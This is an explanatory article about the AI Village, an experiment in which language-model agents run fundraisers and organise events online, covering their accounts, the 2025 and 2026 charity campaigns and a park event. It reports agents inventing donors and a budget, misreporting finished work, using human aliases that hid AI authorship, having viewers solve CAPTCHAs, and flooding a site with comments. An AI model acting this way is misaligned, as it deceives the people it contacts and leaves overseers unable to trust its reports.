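# Accounts, documents, websites and contacts created by agents in the AI Village

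## How the AI Village runs and what its agents are given

The AI Village is an experiment in which AI agents pursue open-ended goals on the real internet while anyone can watch. An AI agent here is a language model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, that repeatedly observes its situation, takes an action such as a click or a message, and sees the result. Each agent has its own computer, and they all share a group chat. Since April 2025 the agents have raised money for charity, gathered a small crowd in a San Francisco park, sold T-shirts and organised a park cleanup. They have also opened shops, blogs and social media accounts, built websites, and emailed many strangers. How much of this they did themselves depends on what the organisers give them in advance and who else can help.

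### Who runs it, and how it grew

Sage runs the AI Village. It is a US charity that also makes forecasting tools and publishes explainers about AI on a site called AI Digest. AI Digest's funding appeal, *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*, gives Sage's team in June 2025 as three people: Adam Binksmith, the director; Zak Miller, who led work on the Village; and Shoshannah Tekofsky, who has since written most of the organisers' posts about it.

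The idea came in large part from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, who pitched it to Sage in August 2024. Kokotajlo published the argument in mid-2025 as *My pitch for the AI Village* and gave $100,000. It held that benchmarks usually give a model a problem that somebody has already narrowed down. Agents in the Village have to work out for themselves what "raise money for charity" involves and which parts of it they can do, and at that time most of their plans failed because they misjudged this. They could also recruit people to help them, as they could in real life but not in most benchmarks. Kokotajlo worried that the same findings might help AI companies move faster, but thought public awareness was worth that risk.

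The Village opened on 2 April 2025 with four agents running for two hours a day. Two came from Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and two from OpenAI (o1 and GPT-4o), according to Hindustan Times' *Bot on earth?*. AI Digest's timeline of the project shows the working day lengthening to three hours on 18 July 2025 and to four on 22 October. The organisers add new frontier models and now rarely retire old ones, so the group grew to 11 agents in March 2026 and more than 15 in June. By August, 27 agents were working eight hours a day, according to Kozobarich's (2026) article in the magazine *Asterisk*, *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. Kokotajlo had expected the $100,000 to bring the Village to about eight hours a day. Reaching that took roughly a year, and by then the Village had far more than four agents.

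Binksmith wrote in *How the AI Village works*, a list of frequently asked questions, that computing and infrastructure cost on the order of $10,000 a month in June 2026. At four hours each weekday, that comes to a little over $100 per hour of running time. A later copy in the organisers' newsletter, AI Village, gives the new eight-hour day (9am to 5pm Pacific time) but the same monthly cost, so the cost figure is probably out of date.

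The organisers usually set a new goal on a Monday by posting a message in the chat. Most goals last one to three weeks, but some run far longer. AI Digest's profile page *Claude Fable 5*, from November 2026, describes an Anthropic model that had been trying to make a profit from its own merchandise store since 6 July, with 6 November as the last day. By then, the agent had worked 790 hours and taken 61,342 actions on its computer.

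Events in the Village often have a day number instead of a date. Day 1 is 2 April 2025, and the count includes weekends, although the agents mostly have them off. Day 438, for instance, is 13 June 2026.

### The loop and the memory

A language model on its own only takes in text and images and puts out text. The software around it, known as a scaffold, turns that into work on a computer:

1. The Village server sends the model a prompt. This holds the organisers' description of the situation and the tools, a reminder of the current goal, the agent's own memory, and the latest chat messages and actions.
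2. The model replies by choosing one tool: click at these coordinates, type this text, run this command, post this message.
3. The server carries out the action, takes a screenshot of the agent's screen and sends a new prompt that includes it. The model picks its next action, and so on.
4. After 40 actions the scaffold prompts the agent to consolidate, which means writing down whatever it wants to keep. The note goes onto the end of its memory, and the agent starts a fresh session with only that memory to go on.
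5. Once the memory passes a certain length, the agent has to rewrite it in shorter form. The organisers encourage it to keep as much as it can and do not accept a ridiculously short version.

Agents working this way complete tasks in small steps. On 25 December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 used three separate stretches at the computer to type the address, subject line and text of a thank-you email. It then pressed send, about six minutes after reporting the first step. The blogger Willison (2025) reconstructed the sequence from the Village's logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*.

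The memory persists across goals for months. An agent can ask a search tool about a range of dates, and a second model answers from the chat transcript, but the agent must first realise that it has forgotten something. Binksmith mentions agents that forget they have a Twitter account and never tweet again. The account still exists, with its password and followers, but the agent no longer uses it.

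Kozobarich describes a less obvious kind of loss, in which a note such as "I checked the document thoroughly" survives each rewriting while the doubts and unfinished checks behind it disappear. The agent then treats the note as fact and tells the other agents, who build on it. As a result, an agent's belief that an email went out or a form worked may be several summaries old.

Claude Fable 5's memory from November 2026 shows what such a file can look like after five months. The agent labels it version 95 and begins it with its goal and a set of "hard rules". The file also points to older versions in an online code repository, with a reminder to read those instead of letting the memory grow back. It lists 427 consolidations. With 61,342 computer actions, that is about one for every 140 actions, well above the interval of 40. Either the interval has changed or the two counters measure different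 things.

The scaffold is nearly the same for every agent. Gemini models get a few extra instructions to prevent clicking mistakes they kept making. DeepSeek-V3.2 cannot process images, so it works only through typed commands, uses a script for its email, and sometimes asks another agent to click for it. The organisers usually split the chat into two rooms, one for the strongest model from each leading developer and one for the rest.

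### Supplied accounts and self-made ones

When an agent joins, the organisers set it up with:

- a Linux computer with internet access, on which it may install any program;
- a Google Workspace account, which brings a Gmail address, documents, spreadsheets and file storage;
- an account on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with membership in the Village's GitHub organisation, where the agents keep their projects.

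The organisers later gave the agents the domain aivillage.dev and a shared token for Cloudflare, a web hosting company, which lets them put websites with databases online. An agent that publishes a website with this token builds the site itself but doesn't have to get a hosting company to accept it as a customer.

Agents must register for everything else themselves. In the first week, Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a Twitter account, and the agents opened a page on the donation site JustGiving. Other agents have since joined Substack, which hosts newsletters, and Printful, which prints and ships merchandise to order. The organisers did not give the agents money at first, and in April 2025 they listed access to it as something they might try later.

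An agent can use its supplied Google account to open self-made accounts on many other websites in a few clicks. These websites offer "Sign in with Google" as an alternative to a registration form. When a user chooses this option, Google confirms the user's name and email address to the website, and the new account is ready without another password or a confirmation email.

Other websites, and some of the same ones at a later stage, require a verification check. The most common is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle or tick-box meant to keep out automated users. It might ask the visitor to pick out all the pictures that contain a bus. Some sites text a code to a phone number and require the user to type it in. The agents' standard kit doesn't include a phone, so this check can stop them even though they could enter the code if they received it. Shops and payment services may also require a legal name, a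 bank account or an identity document, which language models don't have.

People have filled these gaps. During the merchandise contest of summer 2025, the agents could use Binksmith's details wherever a site required a human, according to Gemini 2.5 Pro's *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*. An AI-written summary on AI Digest's timeline reports that two Claude models in the same contest asked viewers in the chat to solve CAPTCHAs for them, and the viewers did, while o3 got stuck on a puzzle about a claw machine and a toy airplane. An account that an agent created itself can therefore still depend on a person for one decisive step, and it matters whether an organiser, a viewer or no one helped.

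### Rules on contact with people

The organisers have changed the rules several times:

- April 2025: The chat is open, and any viewer can write in it. After a week the agents were already getting regular input this way, according to Binksmith, in *Introducing the AI Village*. Viewers got stuck agents moving again, sent them on random quests and sometimes trolled them.
- Summer 2025: During the merchandise contest, which began on 26 June, the organisers try closing the chat to viewers, then reopen it.
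- August 2025: By the end of the month the chat is closed to viewers for good. They can still read it, but only the agents and the organisers write there.
- December 2025: After complaints from people who had received the agents' emails, the organisers add an instruction to the prompt against unsolicited email, and tell the agents the same in a message.
- April 2026: Outreach approval begins. Before contacting people who have not written first, or posting on a website meant for humans, an agent must submit the recipient and the text to the organisers, who approve or refuse. They approve only if the message should be of substantial value to the person receiving it. Replies need no approval, and neither do messages to AI agents outside the Village.

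Binksmith's reason for closing the chat was that later agents could manage alone, while the first ones used computers so badly that they got nowhere without close guidance. Once viewers could no longer chat with the agents, an agent's strategy was much more likely to be its own. This makes results from before and after August 2025 hard to compare, even where the goal was the same.

The two email rules are instructions, which an agent can break. Willison first thought the organisers should have cut off the agents' Google accounts, but then realised that an agent free to use a browser could sign up for webmail elsewhere. The approval tool has a similar limit. When the organisers refuse a request, the agent gets a prompt not to send the message and then decides whether to obey it.

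People can also still reach the agents by email. According to the profile of Claude Fable 5, a viewer named Nervli can read the chat but not post in it, and the agent passed Nervli's questions and suggestions on to dozens of others. The profile also mentions a separate "open-chat village". The organisers rarely step in. In June 2026 Binksmith said they send one message to start a goal and perhaps one to four more over the week, all visible in the chat.

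### What the evidence is worth

The Village website lets anyone replay a past day, with the chat on one side and the agents' screens on the other. These replays are the nearest thing to direct evidence that the public can see without asking permission, but they are awkward to cite. The viewer floomf2653 warns in *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions* that its timestamps may be off by a few minutes, because it is hard to pause many agents' screens at the right moment.

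In June 2026 the organisers opened the underlying data to researchers. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* holds about 123,000 chat messages, 165,000 entries from the agents' memories and 1.14 million individual steps at the computer, with screenshots. Researchers must apply for access, and the organisers review each application by hand. They have removed passwords and keys, hidden a small number of screenshots that showed personal information, and left out the exact prompts. They advise users to check what agents say against the screenshots, because agents, especially older models, misread their screens and misreport what they did.

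That advice applies even more to the machine summaries, the accounts of each goal on the Village website. A Claude model writes them, and each is labelled as possibly containing inaccuracies. The model has not seen inside the computer sessions, so it depends largely on what the agents said in chat. If an agent announces a sale that never happened, the summary may well include it. The summaries are useful for finding out roughly what happened and on which day. They are weak evidence for a number or a success unless another source supports them, and they conflict with the organisers' own figures on merchandise sales.

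The organisers' posts are more reliable on results, since the organisers can check things that the agents cannot be trusted to check. For example, Binksmith went through the agents' Printful accounts before announcing the winner of the merchandise contest, according to a message of 16 July 2025 on the timeline of AI Digest (2025). But the organisers admit that their posts cover only a fraction of what happens, and a charity that raises money for a project has some reason to pick the lively parts. There are few independent accounts. Even Kozobarich, who describes herself as an outside observer, had written a guest post for the organisers' newsletter six months earlier.

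Comparisons over time need the most care because the models, hours, tools and rules have all changed, often together. The organisers publish a dated log of changes to the scaffold so that researchers do not mistake the effect of a new tool for new behaviour. In *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026), which compares two of the Village's fundraisers, Tekofsky calls the project a field experiment and likens it to anthropology in a real village. Joel Becker, who steered more than $70,000 in grants to the project and thinks it should be more ambitious scientifically, wrote on the 2025 funding page that the effective sample size is tiny.

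## The charity fundraisers of 2025 and 2026

On 2 April 2025 the organisers gave the Village its first goal, which was to choose a charity together and raise as much money for it as possible. The agents worked on it for 38 days and raised $1,984. A year later, for the Village's first anniversary, the organisers set the goal again. The models were far more capable by then and produced far more material, but raised only $510. Both totals are fairly reliable because the donation sites publish their own counts. The reason the second is so much smaller is less clear.

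### The donation pages of 2025

The agents chose Helen Keller International, which gives vitamin A supplements to young children. They relied on GiveWell, which compares charities by how much good each dollar does, and cited a cost of about $3,500 per life saved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then opened a JustGiving page for the charity with a target of $3,500. The agents also opened a page with the same target, *Claude's fundraiser for Malaria Consortium*, for supporters in the European Union. They explained there that restrictions on cross-border giving prevented these supporters from donating through the Helen Keller International page. Malaria Consortium gives children preventive medicine during the malaria season.

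In *Season 1 Recap*, Tekofsky writes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to set up a JustGiving page while Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded. The obstacle was a tick-box labelled "I'm not a robot". According to AI Digest's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, which includes a machine summary of the agent's time in the Village, viewers told the agent that ticking the box was its own decision. It tried several times and concluded each time that it could not complete the check. Tekofsky writes instead that the Claude models refused to tick the box. Neither source explains how Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through registration, so it's unclear whether a person helped with the Village's first donation page.

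Most of the money came in a short burst. Binksmith wrote at the time that the agents had raised $300 after the first week. o1 left in mid-April, and its last memory, reproduced in AI Digest's *o1*, gives the total as $400. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's memory for 23 April gives it as $1,678, including $1,451 from 16 supporters of Helen Keller International. If both memories are right, nearly $1,300 arrived in little more than a week. The figures are probably not exact, because the sums Claude 3.5 Sonnet lists for the two charities add up to $1,704. Over the remaining 16 days, the Helen Keller page gained one supporter and $30, while the total on the Malaria Consortium page roughly doubled to $503.

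On the last day, 9 May, the agents made a final appeal on the EA Forum. The forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. The post, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, lists $1,481 from 17 supporters for one fundraiser and $503 from nine for the other, out of a combined target of $7,000. The final totals were the same, so the appeal apparently raised nothing. One reader replied with a link to a newspaper article about JustGiving's charges and suggested not donating through the site.

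The donation pages confirm the totals, apart from a missing 74 cents. The JustGiving page *Claude's fundraiser for Helen Keller International* shows $1,481.00, and the Malaria Consortium page shows $502.26. Some donors paid in pounds and euros, so exchange rates may explain the difference.

### Twitter, Reddit and the press release

The agents divided the social media sites among themselves, but only Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept a campaign going. On a viewer's suggestion, it used ChatGPT to make a profile picture for its Twitter account, showing four AI agents in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. According to AI Digest's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, it spent three computer sessions writing plans for Twitter updates before it posted any. It tweeted updates and held a public question-and-answer session, and by 23 April the account had 177 followers, according to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's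 memory. Near the end it posted jokes about mosquito executives panicking over donations to malaria prevention, which got the best response of anything the agents posted, according to AI Digest's machine summary of the fundraiser.

o1 got no further than the login screen. It tried to sign in to Twitter as @monadguy without using the Google button and met a notice headed "Suspicious login prevented". Twitter wanted a code from a text message or a backup code, and o1 gave up.

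o1's main assignment was Reddit, where users earn "karma" when others vote for their comments. Many of the site's communities only accept posts from accounts with enough karma, so o1 planned to comment until it could post about the fundraiser. According to the machine summary, it needed five attempts to publish one comment, in a thread that compared it favourably with another model. The comment began "I am o1", which disclosed that it was an AI. Tekofsky reports that Reddit then suspended the account for being a bot, before o1 had posted any appeal for donations.

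The other agents could not take over. GPT-4o tried to reach Reddit on several days, but a network security block stopped it every time, according to AI Digest's *GPT-4o*. After restarting a couple of times because it had typed into the wrong fields, Claude 3.5 Sonnet emailed the organisers about the block and the suspension. The agents used Twitter instead.

Three agents worked on a press release. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sent one out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced for days that it had finished drafting one, and continued even after noticing that it was repeating itself. o1 spent six days trying to send one email with the release attached as a PDF. It typed the subject into the recipient field, attached the wrong kind of file, or opened the photo insertion window. Its intended recipients included the Swiss newspaper *Blick* and press@localnews.com, which looks more like a guess than a real newsroom's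 address.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had read that thanking donors leads to further donations, so it opened Gmail, wrote a thank-you email and made up an address to send it to. A person had to tell it that the address did not exist and that debugging would not get the message through. Tekofsky writes that the agent had never considered whether it was able to do the task.

o1 went further and invented the donors. When Binksmith asked about the "major donors" in its strategy, it described three philanthropists and a family foundation. When people doubted this, it replied that it was "not at liberty to confirm or deny" who they were. There were no such people. GPT-4o, meanwhile, spent days on the PIN screen of a cryptocurrency wallet that was meant to take donations. It also drafted rewards for reaching milestones, including virtual meet-and-greets at $2,500.

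### What became of the Twitter accounts

AI Digest's summary of the fundraiser reports that with under three hours left on the last day, nobody could open the shared documents, and both Twitter accounts were "suspended or inaccessible". The summary does not name the second account. It could be Gemini 2.5 Pro's, since Gemini had joined on 24 April and was tweeting by June, or the one that o1 had failed to log in to.

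Later events make a lasting suspension very unlikely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was tweeting mosquito jokes on Day 35, three days before the fundraiser ended. The same summary describes it as the only agent that could keep using Twitter without being suspended or stuck. After the fundraiser, the agents found a volunteer through Twitter to host their June event, according to Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Binksmith for The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Village*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini each posted tweets on 24 June, according to AI Digest's *Holiday*. This is also a machine summary, but it would have to be wrong about both agents.

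"Inaccessible" may still be accurate, because a login check like the one o1 encountered could have locked the agents out for a few hours. AI Digest's timeline also lists Gemini as locked out for two days just after the fundraiser, but doesn't specify of what. So the agents may well have been unable to tweet on 9 May, but they had not lost Claude 3.7 Sonnet's account.

Gemini lost its Twitter account on 24 June. It had been locked out of its Google account, which rejected a password that Gemini believed was correct, so it tweeted at Google for support and included the password in the tweet. Gemini later explained that it had wanted to prove it was the Google account's rightful owner. Twitter suspended Gemini immediately. Claude Opus 4 sent the organisers an urgent email and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tweeted on Gemini's behalf, but neither got the Twitter account back that day.

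Claude 3.7 Sonnet's account kept gaining followers, and Tekofsky, looking back in 2026, put the number in the hundreds. The agent retired in February 2026, six weeks before the next fundraiser.

### The 2026 campaign

The second fundraiser, for Doctors Without Borders (MSF), began on 2 April 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro described 12 agents working together in its appeals, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did most of the campaigning. Many of the others were in the second chat room, busy with a role-playing game that the agents had built. Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, joined the campaign in its last days.

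Claude Opus 4.6 created the 2026 page, *AI Village Turns 1*, on the donation site Every.org, with a target of $5,000. The agents also pointed donors to DonorDrive, MSF's own donation system. In both years the money went straight to the charities, so the agents never needed a bank account.

They published their totals as they went:

| Date in 2026 | Raised so far | Donors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April | $65 | 2 |
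| 7 April | $115 | 3 |
| 9 April | $205 | 5 |
| 10 April | $235 | 6 |
| Mid-April | $320 | 12 |
| Start of a "48-hour sprint" | $350 | 14 |
| End of the campaign | $510 | 17 |

Every.org's charity page, *Doctors Without Borders/Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF)*, lists a slightly lower count for the campaign, at $505 from 16 supporters. The agents counted donations from both Every.org and DonorDrive. *We hit $205 raised!* reports that DonorDrive was still at zero on 9 April. The simplest explanation for the difference is that one person later gave $5 through DonorDrive.

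For the first 12 days the agents were trying to beat $232, a figure they had seen on an old page by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and mistaken for the whole 2025 total. On 10 April, then the deadline, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which blogs as gemini-3-1-pro, announced in *FINAL COUNTDOWN* (2026) that the agents had beaten last year's figure with $235. Another of its posts, *WE DID IT! $232 Benchmark Crushed*, asked readers to help push the total higher before the afternoon. The campaign continued past the deadline, and on 14 April Binksmith told the agents that the real 2025 total was $1,984. Gemini 3.1 Pro published the correction in *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!* (2026).

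The Village's website had the right number throughout. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the only agent to work on the first fundraiser from start to finish, had left, and GPT-5.4 had arrived only on 16 March. According to AI Digest's *GPT-5.4*, this agent re-checked the donation systems before every claim it made about the current campaign. Those checks did not correct a false belief about the previous campaign.

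### A website, a video and one attentive supporter

The agents built a 29-page campaign website, according to AI Digest's machine-generated summary. It had a live donation tracker and a file of the current totals that other software could read. It also had an MSF trivia game, a memory game about medical supplies, a guide to getting employers to match donations, and a poem that would unlock at $500. The agents published the site through the GitHub accounts they had been given. Gemini offered code reviews in return for donations.

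A person who went by Minuteandone followed the campaign closely. Viewers could no longer write in the Village chat, but Minuteandone posted comments that the agents read and acted on. In the best-documented case, Claude Opus 4.6 had made a promotional video, but GPT-5.4 assumed that it was not allowed or able to open a YouTube channel to publish the video. Minuteandone told GPT-5.4 that it could, and it opened one. Its assumption had been the only obstacle, as there was no CAPTCHA or phone check.

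Minuteandone then pointed out that YouTube was cutting off the links in the video's description, and suggested that the agents build a game. Minuteandone also complained that the website's thank-you letter generator felt a bit like lying, since the thanks were not personal and did not come from the agents. In some cases the agents responded within minutes. The summary compares Minuteandone to a quality-control department for the whole campaign, which seems fair given how often the agents had failed to notice problems themselves.

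gemini-3-1-pro (2026), in *New YouTube Video*, used the video to launch the 48-hour sprint, with $350 raised and $500 as the target. The total did pass $500, but three donors gave the last $160, and there is no way to tell whether any of them had seen the video. GPT-5.4 went back to YouTube in May, for a different goal. It made ten explainer videos in a day and judged them not good enough, then spent days polishing another that it never uploaded.

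### Unwelcome on human sites

The agents had less success promoting the campaign than building it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had accounts on the EA Forum, and Gemini's was visibly labelled "(bot)". In a general discussion thread, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) greeted readers from the AI Village and asked for donations. It described MSF as one of the best uses of charitable money "according to EA-aligned analysis", but didn't name any such analysis. A reader linked to the forum's rules and replied that the comments were promotional and so might be spam. The reader added that they might also be off topic, because the agents had not made clear what MSF had to do with effective altruism. Other users downvoted both updates by Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026).

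Hashnode, a blogging site for programmers, deleted a post by Gemini for breaking its guidelines. Gemini also tried Hacker News, a technology forum, and LessWrong, a forum with a lot of discussion about AI. Tekofsky reports that there it learned its writing did not look human.

*$205 Raised for Doctors Without Borders* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026) reports that Binksmith, one of the organisers, then told the agents not to contact people who had not asked for it, or post on websites that had shown no interest in having them. Gemini cancelled a post on IndieHackers, a forum for people with small online businesses, and treated Hacker News and the EA Forum as off limits. On 14 April the organisers introduced the approval tool for outreach, but a bug lost every request the agents made that day. Tekofsky fixed it the next day and told the agents to be more creative than just posting links. *$320 Raised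 for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026) reports that the team was still waiting for decisions about Reddit, GitHub and the EA Forum.

Dev.to, another site where programmers blog, did let Gemini stay. Gemini posted there repeatedly, each time giving a new total and asking readers to become the next donor. Most of these posts drew no comments. In *How 12 AI Agents Collaborated to Raise $205 for Doctors Without Borders* (gemini-3-1-pro), Gemini wrote that the biggest hurdle was establishing trust, not writing code. The agents responded by publishing more records that anyone could check. This seems a reasonable way to reassure a stranger who suspects fraud, but it does little to persuade people who have no particular reason to give.

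GPT-5.4 was posting updates on X (formerly Twitter) to about ten followers. It was evidently not using the account that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had built up, so its updates didn't reach the audience the Village had spent a year gathering there.

### Welcome on sites for AI agents

By 2026 some websites were made for AI agents, and the campaign moved to them. The best known is Moltbook. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a platform similar to Reddit on which AI agents post and reply to one another. Gemini had an account there, but registration required a human to verify it, which someone using the name AliKelDev did by posting a tweet.

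Claude Opus 4.6 concentrated on ClawPrint, a small blogging site for agents. When Tekofsky looked, the site had 37 writers and 3,366 posts, and Opus 4.6 had written all but 190 of its 187,460 comments. If it posted them during the campaign's working hours, it averaged about 2,700 an hour, which would have required a script. The newer Claude Opus 4.7 added a series of 33 posts to the site, several of which retracted earlier ones.

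Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote appeals on 4claw, an imitation of the message board 4chan for agents. Kimi K2.6 posted repetitively on the agents' message boards and then waited. Gemini noticed that the agents on these sites were talking in circles among themselves, and it noted threads to avoid. When it later condensed its memory, it rewrote this sensible note as a warning about "context collapse within the simulation".

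Agents don't donate, so these appeals could only work if an agent passed them on to a person. Minuteandone had suggested the line "Tell your human to donate to MSF." This occasionally worked. One message on the donation page is from a Claude Opus 4.6 outside the Village and "his principal Evan", who had come across the Village when its agents were contacting others. AliKelDev also donated, after helping Gemini with its Moltbook account. At least two of the 17 donors were therefore connected with the Village through other AI agents or their websites. That is very few donors for nearly 190,000 comments, although Dev.to and the EA Forum have no clearly identified donors.

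### How large the difference is

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38 days | about 23 days |
| Running time | 66 hours | about 68 hours |
| Raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Donors | 26 | 17 |
| Average per donor | $76 | $30 |
| Twitter followers | 177 after three weeks | about 10 |

The running time for 2026 is an estimate that assumes four hours on each weekday up to 24 April, the last day in AI Digest's summary. This is consistent with Tekofsky's remark that the organisers wanted a similar number of hours in both years. On these figures, the agents raised about $30 per hour in 2025 and $7.50 in 2026. The 2026 total was 26% of the 2025 total.

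From 2025 to 2026, the number of donors fell by about a third and the average donation fell by 60%, so smaller donations account for more of the drop in the total than the decline in donors does. If the 17 donors of 2026 had each given the 2025 average, the total would have been about $1,300.

The numbers of donors are also very small. If donors give independently of one another, a campaign that can expect 26 of them will quite often get 21 or 31, and one that can expect 17 will often get 13 or 21. The difference of nine donors is about 1.4 times the standard error, which measures how much such a difference typically varies by chance, so chance alone could explain it. The averages depend heavily on a few generous people, such as those who together gave more than $1,000 in the third week of April 2025. One more donation of $500 would have doubled the 2026 total.

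The gap may therefore have been partly luck, whatever else explains it. None of this shows that the 2025 models were better fundraisers, and Tekofsky does not suggest that they were.

### Three explanations and some others

Tekofsky's main explanation is that viewers, who had been the main source of donations in 2025, were less excited to follow the agents in 2026. She says this was because they could no longer talk to the agents in the chat and because an AI-run fundraiser was no longer much of a novelty. She also points out that the agents aimed most of their promotion at other AIs.

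Some direct evidence suggests that the chat brought in money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's memory lists the first four donors to Malaria Consortium. Two of them, ImaginativeLocust and HorribleSwan, have names similar to those of chat viewers such as PracticalSlug and GrandPorpoise. The memory also marks ImaginativeLocust's £20 donation as anonymous, so the agent presumably learned the name in the chat. A viewer called ConvincingLark proposed to add $2 for every dollar donated, up to $60. Someone called Number72 offered a unit of the cryptocurrency Solana, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was still following up by email on the last day.

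The chat was open for all 38 days, but donations to Helen Keller International almost stopped after the first three weeks. Viewers also took up a lot of the agents' time by asking for games of Wordle, a four-day itinerary for Warsaw and maths exercises in Spanish. They prompted an attempt to set up a page on OnlyFans, a site best known for pornography. The organisers had to start moderating the chat earlier than planned. The open chat probably helped on balance, but the record doesn't show by how much.

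Novelty could explain why about 85% of the 2025 money came in the first 22 days. It fits the 2026 campaign less well, because the agents raised $235 in their first nine days and $275 in the next two weeks, with no early rush that then faded. The novelty could have worn off before they started, or the later half of the campaign could equally have been better, with the video, the games and a correct target.

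The third explanation, promotion aimed at other AIs, is partly a result of other changes. Tekofsky traces it to the previous week's goal, for which the agents had been contacting AI agents outside the Village. Gemini's account on Dev.to attributes it to Binksmith's instruction, saying that once the agents could not post on most human websites, they turned to those that welcomed them. These explanations may both be true. But if Gemini is right, the underlying cause was the new rule on outreach and the hostility of human websites, and the agents posted thousands of comments on ClawPrint as a substitute.

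Tekofsky's list also leaves out several changes. Helen Keller International was a GiveWell favourite with a memorable price for saving a life, while MSF was not an obvious choice for the effective altruists the agents approached in both years. The 2026 agents had no established Twitter account. For more than half the campaign, they also believed they needed only $232 to set a record, which may have made their appeals sound less urgent than an accurate target of $2,000 would have.

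At least half a dozen causes could have contributed to the difference between the two fundraisers, and the totals alone are not enough to work out how much each one mattered. To test the effect of the chat, the organisers would have to run fundraisers at around the same time, with similar models and the same charity, and let viewers write in only some of them. They would need several of each kind because totals also depend on who happens to donate. The effect of novelty would be even harder to test, because each fundraiser makes the next one less novel.

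The 2026 agents had no viewers in the chat and much less human help than in 2025, but they still needed help when they had wrongly assumed something or when a website required a person. Tekofsky describes the second run as showing their fully autonomous capabilities, but Minuteandone had to get the video onto YouTube, AliKelDev had to verify the Moltbook account, and Binksmith had to correct the target.

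## The story event in Dolores Park, June 2025

After the 2025 fundraiser, the organisers let the agents choose their own goal, and the agents wanted to write an interactive story. When the organisers hinted that this was a modest aim for a team of frontier models, the agents combined it with a suggestion from Twitter, according to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*. Their new goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. They worked on it for two hours each weekday from 16 May to 18 June, about 48 hours in all. On the last evening, 23 people gathered in Dolores Park in San Francisco to hear the story.

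Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took part throughout. The fourth agent was GPT-4.1 for a few days, then OpenAI's o4-mini for a few more, and Claude Opus 4 for the rest.

The organisers call this the first event ever organised by AI. Larissa Schiavo, the volunteer who read the story aloud, gives an outside account of the evening in *PRIMARY HOPE*. She says she was only vaguely aware of the Village before she saw a tweet asking for help.

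### What the agents made

The story, "Resonance", takes place in a future city whose government secretly harvests an energy called flux from its citizens. At three points the audience votes on what the hero, Elian, does next. GPT-4.1 wrote it in the chat within hours. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, the machine summary of this goal, describes a later search through Google Drive that found only fragments in several documents. On its first day, o4-mini announced that the story was about 4,500 words long, although it had never opened the draft.

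| Item | Who worked on it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Story in Google Slides | GPT-4.1, Sonnet, Opus | Schiavo read it aloud; one branch made no sense |
| Website on Google Sites | The agents together | Displayed the slides to anyone who visited |
| RSVP form | Sonnet and others | Links failed for days; eight sign-ups two days before the event |
| Posters | o3 and others | Schiavo received two; o3's was a solid block of yellow |
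| QR code for the story | Opus | Did not work |
| Emails to venues | Opus (4), Sonnet (3), o3 (1) | No venue |
| Feedback survey | The agents together | Sent to attendees afterwards |

The agents made most of this with the Google accounts they were given, so they rarely had to register anywhere. Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution that the organisers withheld the passwords because the agents might have shown them on the public stream. An agent that Google logged out therefore had to get a person to sign it back in. Some agents flooded the chat with requests or asked other agents to email the help desk for them.

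The agents also had trouble sharing links and files. They made several RSVP forms that the public could not open, and o3 kept posting links with the end missing. Viewers eventually taught the agents to paste links with Ctrl-V instead of typing them from memory. Gemini had made some better artwork with an online image generator, but never got it into the slides. It tried to send an image through the chat as a long string of text, but the chat cut the string off. It then emailed a different image to all the agents, who ignored it. The organisers found the artwork on Gemini's computer after the event.

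### The venue search and the telephone

Binksmith estimates that the agents spent about 14 days looking for a venue. They had no money but believed they had $2,000, and o3 had started the search based on this invented budget. They ranked expensive places in spreadsheets and checked them for wheelchair access and audio equipment. They sent eight emails to venues in 26 days.

At least one real venue seems to have replied, although Binksmith recalled that none did. According to AI Digest's recap, Sonnet negotiated with one by email until it learned that the price was $7,500. The machine summary identifies the venue as The Melody SF and gives a price range of $7,500 to $15,500. Other places required permits or charitable status, or needed more notice than the agents could give. Oakland Public Library had a suitable free room, but it closed at 5:30pm on Saturdays and the agents wanted to start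 at 7pm.

After a viewer suggested that venues might mistake emails signed "Claude 3.7 Sonnet" for spam, the agents gave themselves human names. o3 became Olivia Zhao, apparently because the O and the Z resemble "o3", and the others started calling it Olivia in the chat. Sonnet became Claude Sinclair. These names may have made the emails look more normal, but they hid from the recipients that an AI had written to them.

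When the library did not answer, Opus concluded that someone would have to phone. It recognised that it couldn't, and Sonnet emailed the organisers to ask them to call. o3 insisted that it could handle the calls, and an agent, apparently o3, reported being on the phone with Miller, one of the organisers. Ten minutes after Sonnet's email, a viewer offered to make the call, then pointed out that the library took bookings online.

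The agents still wanted to phone other venues and could not count on a volunteer next time, so they tried to open accounts with every service that seemed relevant. These included Zoom, best known for video calls; TextNow and Google Voice, which provide phone numbers over the internet; and Twilio, which lets software place calls and send texts. AI Digest reports these attempts but no working phone line. Gemini was still trying to get into TextNow after the agents had settled on a park and had no more venues to call.

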